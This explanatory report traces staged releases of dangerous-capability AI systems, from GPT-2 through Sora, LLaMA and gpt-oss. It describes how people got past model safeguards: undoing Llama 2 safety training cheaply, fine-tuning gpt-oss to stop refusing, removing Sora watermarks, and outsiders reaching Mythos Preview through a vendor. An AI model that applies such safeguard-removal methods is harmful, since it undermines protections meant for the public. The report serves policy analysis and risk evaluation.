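# Staged release of AI systems with dangerous capabilities: what developers promised and what they did

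## What staged release means and how it is supposed to reduce harm

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system available in planned steps, with time between the steps to learn about its dangers and reduce them. A developer may begin with a few selected users, or with a weaker version of the system, and open the system to everyone later. AI companies have promised staged releases since 2019, usually for systems they feared people would misuse.

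In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news or impersonate others. All four were public nine months later, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says a small number of partners received the model for defensive work instead. Nine weeks later, the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model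 for general use* (2026).

Both developers promised caution and widened access within the year. The value of the delay depends on whether each developer learned something during it that made the wider release safer.

### The working parts

A stage is one step of a release, defined by who may use the system and under which limits. A gate is the point between two stages at which someone decides whether to go on. An exit criterion is a condition that the developer states beforehand and must meet before moving to the next stage. For instance, a developer might promise to release a model to the public only after outside testers have tried and failed to get working attack code from it. A restricted release gives access only to users the developer has selected or approved, while a general release gives access to any customer or member of the public.

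Developers stage releases in different ways. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of safety measures for standards writers, describes two forms. In one, the developer gives more people access over time. In the other, the developer first lets people use the model on its own servers and later gives them the model itself. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, releasing smaller versions of the model before larger ones.

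With hosted access, users send requests to a model and receive answers, but the model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor, limit or end its use. The alternative is open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers that the model learned in training and that make it work. The developer cannot take the weights back once they are available for download.

Two kinds of document accompany many releases. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and a system card is its report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger controls. A release decision need not follow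 from either document. In a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model. A developer can therefore restrict a model under a written rule or by a one-off judgement, and outsiders will find the judgement much harder to check.

Stages also differ from tiers of access, which can exist side by side indefinitely. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page for its programme to secure critical software, announced three tiers for qualifying security professionals. Tiers like these form a staged release only if the developer plans to move people or capabilities from one to the next.

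### From fully closed to fully open

The most common classification of these choices comes from Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options in six levels from closed to open. The more open a system is, the better outsiders can study it and the less control the developer has over what they do with it.

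| Level | What outsiders get | What control the developer loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | None | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Part of the system, or access for some people | Control over whatever is already out | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Questions and answers through a simple interface | The sole say over what people ask of the model | Midjourney |
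| Cloud or programming interface | A connection for their own software, sometimes with the option to train the model further | Some secrecy, and direct sight of the end user | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Monitoring, withdrawal and updates of every copy | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, the training data and the code | Control over who can rebuild the system or make variants | BLOOM |

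A developer gives up fairly little control when it moves from a simple hosted interface to a programming interface. Outside researchers worked out the sizes of GPT-3's versions by querying it, but OpenAI could still see the traffic, cap the number of requests and cut off an account. A developer loses most of its control when it makes the weights downloadable. Toh and Jain note that after release a host can watch for abuse, slow a user down, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. None of these measures works on a copy on someone else's machine. They also cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 of computing.

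*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) separates the model (weights, code and data) from the system that people use, which may add an external content filter, usage logs and an interface. It treats safety measures as a property of the system. This distinction helps to explain why releasing the weights removes so many safeguards at once, since someone who downloads only the weights does not get the filter or the logs.

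The gradient can mislead because it shows staged release as a single level of access, when a staged release moves a model from one level to another over time. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, which was released in stages, would count as downloadable today. The gradient can also obscure that who gets access is a separate choice from how they get it. A developer can offer a hosted model to ten laboratories or to everyone. It can also give weights only to approved researchers, though Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers share things with each other.

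Closed release also has risks. Only the developer can study a fully closed system, and Solaiman argues that developers rarely have all the expertise needed to foresee its effects. A first stage that is too narrow will therefore teach the developer very little. Solaiman also worries that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) sets out a theory for the middle of the release gradient. Under structured access, people use an AI system through a channel that the developer controls. The developer must restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Hosting the model is the obvious way to prevent this, since users cannot remove the safeguards from a model they never hold.

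*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary for the research organisation GovAI, presents structured access as a partial solution to what technology policy calls the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can reverse a technology's effects by the time they become apparent. Under structured access, a developer that discovers serious harm can withdraw the model or narrow its uses. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through a programming interface with rules against uses such as targeted political advertising. Researchers still studied the model's truthfulness and biases through that interface.

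Structured access sets the conditions under which people can use a model, while staged release is a sequence of steps that widens access. A developer can use either without the other, but they work well together. As long as every stage so far has been hosted, the developer can still return to a more restricted one, but it loses that option once it releases the weights openly.

### How staging is supposed to work

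Staged release is supposed to reduce harm by giving the developer evidence about what can go wrong before many people can use the full system. The developer first releases the system to a few people, or releases a weaker version, and uses what it learns from their use to add safeguards or make repairs. The next, larger group of users should then encounter a safer system, or a better-prepared world, than they would have on the first day.

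Limiting access does some good even if nobody learns anything from it. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a flaw may do less damage while access is narrow, and that a developer with a few hosted customers can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. This benefit lasts only until access widens. If nothing has changed by then, the same harm occurs later and at full scale, so staged release differs from plain delay only if developers learn from the earlier stages.

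OpenAI planned to use findings from the smaller versions of GPT-2 to decide what to do with the larger ones. It gave four universities and research centres access to the larger models to study misuse, bias and detection, and it watched online forums for signs that anyone was adapting the model to cause harm. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped the delay would give others time to react, including the public, who would need to become more sceptical of what they read.

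The evidence can lead a developer to change the system itself by adding refusal training, account checks or classifiers (separate automated systems that detect and block risky requests). It can also lead to changes outside the system, such as repairs to vulnerable software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects, and the model flagged 23,019 vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Those figures are the model's own estimates, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that Mozilla has begun to repair 81 serious Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with a later model for security work.

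In *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic says that it is developing the safeguards a broad release would require, and adds, "The preview is how we learn to do that responsibly." Fable 5 did arrive with safeguards, which Axios describes as preventing everyday programmers from using the model to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. These sources establish the order of events and the purpose, but not that the preview taught Anthropic how to build the safeguards, which it might have built just as well from internal testing. Showing that would require more specific evidence, such as a type of misuse that appeared among the partners and a block that Anthropic designed in response.

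### What has to be true for it to work

Staged release depends on access staying with the early users. Those users can share a password or a screen, and anyone who has the weights can send them to others. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that as more people are admitted, a leak becomes more likely and its source harder to find. Stability AI intended to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days. Developers therefore have to weigh the additional evidence they would get from a larger first group against the higher risk of a leak.

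The evidence also has to be able to change the decision. Solaiman defines staged release as release over a "predetermined amount of time", but if the date is fixed, evidence of harm can emerge without changing it. OpenAI left itself more room in 2019, when it wrote that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of its decisions. An exit criterion would bind a developer more tightly, but plans often lack one. For example, OpenAI said that it would extend GPT-6 Cyber from a few customers to all approved ones "over the coming weeks", and NDTV reported no condition for the expansion.

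Even an open-minded developer may get the wrong kind of evidence from an early stage. Vetted security teams at large companies are unlikely to behave as criminals would, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence of how a public release would go. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-2. It monitored public forums, but Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminal groups.

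Finally, staged release works only if rivals do not release the same capability first. A malicious user who cannot get one company's restricted model will turn to an equally capable model without restrictions, and only one developer needs to release one. The replication lag, which is the time until a competitor offers something comparable, therefore limits what a developer can gain by waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that the Chinese developer DeepSeek shortened this lag for American companies in January 2025, when it published the weights of its reasoning model R1. Waiting can still reduce harm after a rival's release, however, if the rival's model is hard to run. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it, which puts the model out of reach for many people who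 could download it.

### Rollouts that only look staged

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. This is the order of a staged release, but eleven days is little time for the research on social harms that Solaiman has in mind, which generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Many other launches happen in steps for reasons that have little to do with danger.

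A company that is short of computing capacity may admit users in batches as it installs more machines. The same restriction can serve both safety and capacity, which makes the company's motive hard for outsiders to determine. Solaiman notes, for example, that a cap on requests per user both hinders attacks and keeps the infrastructure from being overloaded.

A company may also sell early access. The first users are then those who pay most, whether or not they can be trusted with a dangerous tool. The developer can identify customers to some extent from their payments, but can't learn anything about their intentions that way.

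The company may instead be running an ordinary product test, such as an A/B test, in which it gives two versions to two groups of users and compares the results. Such tests are good at finding crashes, slow answers and features that people dislike, but poor at finding rare and deliberate misuse, which may not occur at all in a small sample of ordinary customers.

Companies' descriptions tend not to separate these. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that seven of them describe the stages of their releases. Its list of typical stages includes A/B tests and availability in certain countries as well as internal use and trials by trusted outside testers. Google says that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers, then open it to a small portion of its users, such as "Gemini Ultra users first". Ultra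 is a premium subscription, so that last step could be early access for good customers, a way to spread the load, a safety precaution or some mixture. A rollout is a staged release in the sense used here if a dangerous finding among the first users would stop it from going further, but not if only a lack of servers or a software fault would, however many steps it has.

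## Releasing by model size and by number of users, from GPT-2 to Sora

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it promised only to discuss its release strategy in public six months later, not to release the model in stages. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a model trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It feared that the model could be used for fake news, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

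OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that with a delay, fewer organisations would be able to publish one at first and the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. Some critics later attacked a stronger claim that OpenAI had not made, that secrecy would keep the technology away from propagandists.

The term "staged release" appeared in May 2019, when OpenAI published a second version of GPT-2 and added an update to its post. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a change of stance. OpenAI released the last version on 5 November, the same day Synced published *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

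| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on social impacts and a model-sharing contract for others to use |
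| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI used size as a stand-in for danger because larger versions of GPT-2 wrote coherent text more reliably. It published the weights of each version, so after each stage it controlled only the larger versions it had not yet released.

### What OpenAI and its partners studied between releases

In two studies reported by Solaiman and colleagues, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more believable news. In the earlier study, they gave the three largest versions the opening paragraphs of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions scored around 75%, which was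 statistically similar to real New York Times articles.

Hand-picked drafts show what a patient propagandist could produce, but they provide little evidence about automated spam. For the follow-up, OpenAI used each version to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean ship, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model.

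The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. The full model's best stories also did better than its average suggests. Nineteen readers gave it top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million version. Many readers explained away errors because the story seemed plausible, and none wrote that they thought a machine had written it.

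OpenAI meanwhile studied whether software could detect GPT-2's text. It tested a simple detector, which used only the frequency of words and word pairs, on a set of texts, half of them real, so guessing would have scored 50%. The detector was right 88% of the time with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% with the largest. These scores rose to 97% and 93% when each next word was limited to the 40 most likely, which makes the text more predictable. By November, OpenAI had built a better detector from RoBERTa, a Facebook language model, that detected the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy.

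A detector that is right 95% of the time would still work poorly on a large website. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of post. It would catch 95 of the 100, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote, so about five in six flags would be false. With 99.9% accuracy, it would raise only about ten false flags. In its August post, OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

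To study deliberate misuse, researchers at a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of texts: white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist writings and Marxist-Leninist works. They then generated about 50 texts per ideology by having each copy complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The copies quickly reproduced the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, with occasional lapses. The further training also sharply reduced the accuracy of Grover, an existing detector of machine-written text, though Grover almost never misclassified human writing as a machine's. The researchers concluded that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would be reasonable grounds for suspecting an account or network.

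In November, Solaiman and colleagues described the other two partners' projects as under way and reported no results from either. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how further training affects detection.

OpenAI searched for misuse of GPT-2 and found no attacks. On the forums it watched, people discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that they were writing the code. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute that interest to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had drawn the attention of some of the people it was worried about. The researchers also mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but don't say which governments or for what purpose.

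The partners' contract with OpenAI required them to report on their research every four weeks and to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. They could publish only with OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse it only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground. The Middlebury and Cornell findings were unwelcome, which suggests that OpenAI did not use this power to hide bad news.

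### Whether any finding could have stopped the next release

In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It did not say which findings or how much misuse would change it. The plan therefore had no criterion for ending the staged release, so outsiders could not check the evidence against one.

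OpenAI kept releasing larger versions of GPT-2 although the research gave it reasons for caution. In August, it released the 774-million-parameter version in a post that also said the credibility results had made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November, its best detector was still well short of the accuracy it considered necessary, and the Middlebury team had shown that extremists could adapt the model for propaganda. OpenAI reported both findings when it released the full model.

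In its final post, in November, OpenAI explained that the credibility scores made it more inclined to publish the full model because the increase over the 774-million-parameter version was small. That increase was 0.19 points, but the increase over the version released in May was 0.84. Comparing a model with the previous release is sensible when a slightly weaker model is already permanently public. But a developer that always does this can end up releasing a much more capable model through a series of small increases, without ever finding a reason to stop.

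OpenAI also gave a reason that did not depend on the findings. Others had published larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 no longer kept much from anyone, but OpenAI said it had continued with its original plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. A visible disinformation campaign using the 774-million-parameter version would probably have delayed the last stage, but it is hard to think of a research result that would have.

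### Copies, and developers that also held back

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated what it would take to copy the model (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*). He multiplied the computing time OpenAI had needed for GPT-2's predecessor by ten, since GPT-2 was about ten times as large. This gave 80 graphics processors for a month, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying eight processors instead would cost about $20,000, and the work would take ten months. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

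His estimate proved fairly accurate. In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, three months before OpenAI released the original. Their write-up, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students, who had never worked on language models, adapted the published code of Grover, which researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington had built to generate and detect fake news. Since OpenAI had not released its training data, they collected their own by following links that Reddit users had recommended. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets they tried.

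Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that two beginners had just shown it was not. They also thought that releasing the model would help defenders, because the best tools for recognising machine-written text were the models that generated it. They say they tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success.

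Their argument about defence has some weight, but OpenAI's experiments count against part of it. A detector based on RoBERTa, which does not generate text, outperformed one based on a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. Detectors did need text from the larger GPT-2 models, because those trained only on the output of smaller ones did worse. OpenAI had published such samples in May, about 250,000 for each model and setting. Outsiders could therefore work on detection without the full model, but they needed it to study what happens after an attacker trains it further. The Middlebury results suggest that this was the harder problem.

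Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, chose instead to withhold his copy of GPT-2. In June he had announced that he would publish it on 1 July and invited people to change his mind. He changed it after talking to OpenAI's researchers and others. He still thought that GPT-2 itself posed little danger, but had come to believe that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns so that they would already be in the habit when someone built a truly dangerous system. He gave up little, because his copy appears to have been weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released. In *Addendum*, a note on the model's quality, he wrote that the model might still save someone else computing time, but that releasing it would undermine his message.

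Several organisations also held models back. Grover's developers gave researchers early access and released their largest versions later. Hugging Face kept some of its language models private, and the Israeli company AI21 released only a version of its text generator no larger than the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet released a full-sized model. These groups' restraint, which lasted about six months, did more to preserve the delay than the difficulty of replicating GPT-2.

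### The charge of hype

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention, and The Next Web reported their complaints within weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they all publish on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, said that no researcher he knew had been able to see the large model. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that people should perhaps stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, whether or not it meant to, by combining news of one model with a general argument about the ethics of publishing.

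OpenAI's representatives replied that they had never claimed to know GPT-2 was dangerous. They said they were not sure it was safe and were concerned about text generators in general. Jack Clark, the company's policy director, said he wanted to start a conversation about how to assess such risks. He later told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many precedents if it ever built much more powerful AI, and that OpenAI was setting one because none existed.

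The press strategy conflicted with that aim. A developer that wants help assessing a risk should show the model to people who can assess it, but OpenAI formed its research partnerships only after the headlines. Still, a desire for publicity does not explain why OpenAI then spent nine months on detectors, surveys and contracts that attracted far less coverage. Howard, who reported that most academics in the field were hostile, thought it was irrelevant whether the method was new. He believed OpenAI had shown what was possible and that people outside the field were right to be amazed.

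A related complaint was that withholding the model hurt the wrong people. Howard pointed out that a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford $100,000, while small organisations could not and would have to defend themselves against tools they had never used. But he also saw value in a few months' warning, which computer security researchers give each other before they publish a flaw, and he ended undecided. Others in MIT Technology Review liked the idea of staged release better than its first use. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

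OpenAI never published the full training dataset, which affected research for longer than the nine-month delay did. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the students' substitute, OpenWebText, was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in a month. Two of OpenAI's critics had collected OpenWebText because OpenAI would not share its own data. Facebook then used it as part of the training data for RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI built its best detector.

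Looking back at GPT-2 after five years, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported the original announcement's recommendation that governments monitor the technology more systematically.

### Staging by number of users: GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

OpenAI staged the release of its next model, GPT-3, by number of users instead of model size. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern recalls in *Scaling hypothesis* that it arrived without a blog post or press campaign and that few researchers took an interest. In June 2020 OpenAI opened a programming interface to a limited group of customers in a private test, and everyone else had to join a waiting list. The early users had access to the largest version of the model.

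OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for this arrangement. Fees would pay for its research, and few organisations could have run such a large model themselves. Hosting the model also let OpenAI respond to misuse, and it reviewed customers' applications before they went live.

OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021 for developers in the countries it served, saying that progress on safety had made this possible. It had added a filter for harmful content, trained models to follow instructions more reliably and written clearer rules for developers. By then, customers had alternatives. AI21 had opened an interface to a model about the same size as GPT-3 in August 2021. In June, the volunteer group EleutherAI had published the weights of GPT-J, a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters. Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 two years earlier, was one of the group's founders.

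OpenAI learned about misuse from the private test that it could not have discovered by watching forums. In March 2022 the company wrote that it had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns, but that the misuse it encountered included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, in smaller steps. It invited a small group of users in April 2022. In May it reported that these users had made more than 3 million images, and that its systems or other users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week, and in July it started inviting a million people from the waiting list. It ended the list on 28 September, when more than 1.5 million people were using the system.

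OpenAI at first barred users from sharing realistic faces or uploading photographs of real people, then lifted both restrictions after improving its filters. This is closer to the theory of staged release than anything in the GPT-2 case, because OpenAI tied particular permissions to particular safeguards. The low rate of violations is weaker evidence. It includes only detected violations, by users who had waited for an invitation and could lose access.

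Competition may also have influenced the timing. Midjourney, a rival image generator, opened to the public in July 2022, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August, after they had leaked. OpenAI said it ended its waiting list because it had learned from use and strengthened its filters, and did not mention either rival. It had strengthened the filters, but it also risked losing users to services without a waiting list, and the order of events fits both explanations.

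### Voice Engine and Sora

In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a tool that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and already used it for the preset voices in its products, but it gave the cloning function only to a few partners, such as health and education companies. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also put a hidden watermark in the audio to trace recordings. It cited the risk of impersonation in an election year and urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities.

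OpenAI did not commit to a wider release of Voice Engine. It said the small tests would help it decide whether and how to offer the tool at scale, and a year later the general public still could not use it. Voice Engine is the clearest case here of a first stage that did not lead automatically to a second. Withholding the tool did little to keep voice cloning from the public, because ElevenLabs had been selling the capability since early 2023. In January 2024, two months before OpenAI's preview, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

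OpenAI eventually released Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, to the public. It previewed Sora in February 2024, gave access to outside safety testers and a group of artists and filmmakers, and promised to take several safety measures before putting it in its products. In November, some of the artists briefly let the public use Sora through their access, to protest that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity.

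OpenAI released a faster version, Sora Turbo, to paying ChatGPT users in December 2024, but not at first in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Runway, Luma and the Chinese company Kuaishou had offered video generators to the public by then. OpenAI marked Sora's videos with a visible watermark and with hidden data about their origin. It also blocked sexual deepfakes and let only a small number of users upload images of people. The artists in the preview had said the visible watermark hindered their work, and OpenAI cited their feedback in its system card as a reason for letting some paying users download videos without it.

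The more serious problems came with Sora 2, which OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025 in an app where people could share videos and insert their friends into them. At first, the app was open only by invitation in the United States and Canada. People could appear in videos only if they had recorded themselves and given permission, which they could later withdraw. The invitations did not keep the number of users small, since people downloaded the app a million times in less than five days.

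Users soon filled the Sora app with copyrighted characters, because OpenAI had expected rights holders to opt out if they objected. Within days, OpenAI promised rights holders more control. The consent rule covered living people but not historical figures, and users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October, OpenAI blocked his likeness at his estate's request and allowed representatives of recently deceased people to ask for the same. A few days later, it acknowledged that the app had also produced the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and said it had strengthened its protections. Researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, got Sora 2 to make videos supporting 16 of the 20 false claims they tried. Other people published tools that removed the watermark.

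OpenAI made these fixes during the invitation stage, as a staged release is meant to allow. But strangers had already seen the videos by then, and a smaller first group could have exposed the exception for historical figures just as well.

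## Leaks, open weights and the limits of controlled access

OpenAI could block Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness for every Sora user at once because the model ran only on OpenAI's servers. If people had been running their own copies, the block would not have affected them. A developer that stages a release needs to keep this kind of control until the next stage. If outsiders gain access early, the consequences depend mainly on whether they have an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights.

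A developer can close a user's account to stop them from querying the model. The user will still know about any software flaw they have already used it to find, but the developer may have a record of their requests that shows whom to warn. If the user had the weights, they could keep using the model unobserved and give copies to others.

Sharing weights with a limited group is riskier than it may appear. Suppose 100 approved researchers hold the weights and each independently has a 1% chance of passing them on. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten researchers, it is about 10%. If the same 100 people had hosted accounts instead, a careless one would let in a few extra users, and the developer could remove them once it found them.

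### Three failures of controlled access

According to Solaiman, Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. Stability AI published them itself on 22 August 2022, under a licence that banned various harmful uses and with an image filter that users could switch off. The company had always meant to publish the weights, so the leak only made them available sooner than planned. But it showed that a company cannot count on having all the time it has set aside for safety work.

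Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the online forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people were already sharing the files directly. The company acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process and said it would keep giving researchers access because it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

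Other people built on LLaMA within days. By mid-March, a programmer had made it run on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions. The team soon took down the public demonstration of its model, Alpaca, because of hosting costs and the model's false and harmful answers. The training method and data stayed online, so anyone with a copy of LLaMA could reproduce Alpaca.

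In June 2023, the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that it should have known LLaMA would spread with so few protections. Their criticism of the release arrangement is fair, though LLaMA was no more capable than models anyone could already use through a paid interface. Solaiman considers restricting downloads to selected people unreliable, but still thinks it hinders misuse somewhat. Such restrictions may be worthwhile for a model that would do little harm if it leaked, but not for one whose developer could not accept a leak.

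When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it kept the model's weights on servers it controlled or trusted. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement, through the environment of an Anthropic vendor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The group reportedly said it wanted to try out an unreleased model and had not used it for attacks.

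Unlike Meta, Anthropic could still cut off the outsiders' access, because they could use the model but had no copy of it. But if Anthropic learned of the group only from reporters, its monitoring had missed two weeks of use. Contractors and vendors may also be able to reach a restricted model, so a developer that checks only its customers can miss other people with access.

### Staging a release that ends in open weights

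A developer can still stage the release of an open-weight model, as long as it learns everything it wants to before publishing the weights. It can first host the model and watch how people misuse it, then test what the model does without safeguards, and then decide whether to publish.

The hosted stage shows how people use a model with its safeguards in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. The developer therefore still has to test the most dangerous model that someone could make from the weights, which may be quite different from the one it is publishing.

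In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, without first running them as a public service. It announced the project in March and postponed the release twice. In June, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the first delay was because the research team had done something unexpected and impressive. In July, a few days before the new date, he postponed the release again for more safety tests, without setting another date, and noted that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the models on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

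Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They modified the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters, as a well-equipped attacker might. They first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. To make it as dangerous as they could in biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it to solve practice challenges that involve breaking into a computer system.

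OpenAI retrained the model to test whether an attacker could bring it up to the "High" level of the company's safety framework, and whether publishing it would substantially advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The retrained model scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below "High" in both biology and hacking. It did somewhat better in biology than existing open-weight models, but the researchers judged the difference small. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group agreed that the model had not reached "High", and the company released it.

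This was a better release check than any OpenAI had used for GPT-2. Releasing the model after a bad result would have contradicted a written policy, and the company could plausibly have postponed the release again or retrained the model. Outside experts also reviewed the method, though OpenAI rejected some of their recommendations. The public did not learn what OpenAI had been testing for until the company published the results with the models.

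The tests also had to cover a longer period than tests of a hosted model, which OpenAI can re-examine when someone invents a better way to train it or connects it to better tools. In 2025, OpenAI had to allow for whatever people would later do with the gpt-oss weights, though its researchers could try only the methods they knew. A wide margin below the threshold would make this less worrying, but nobody knows how wide it would have to be.

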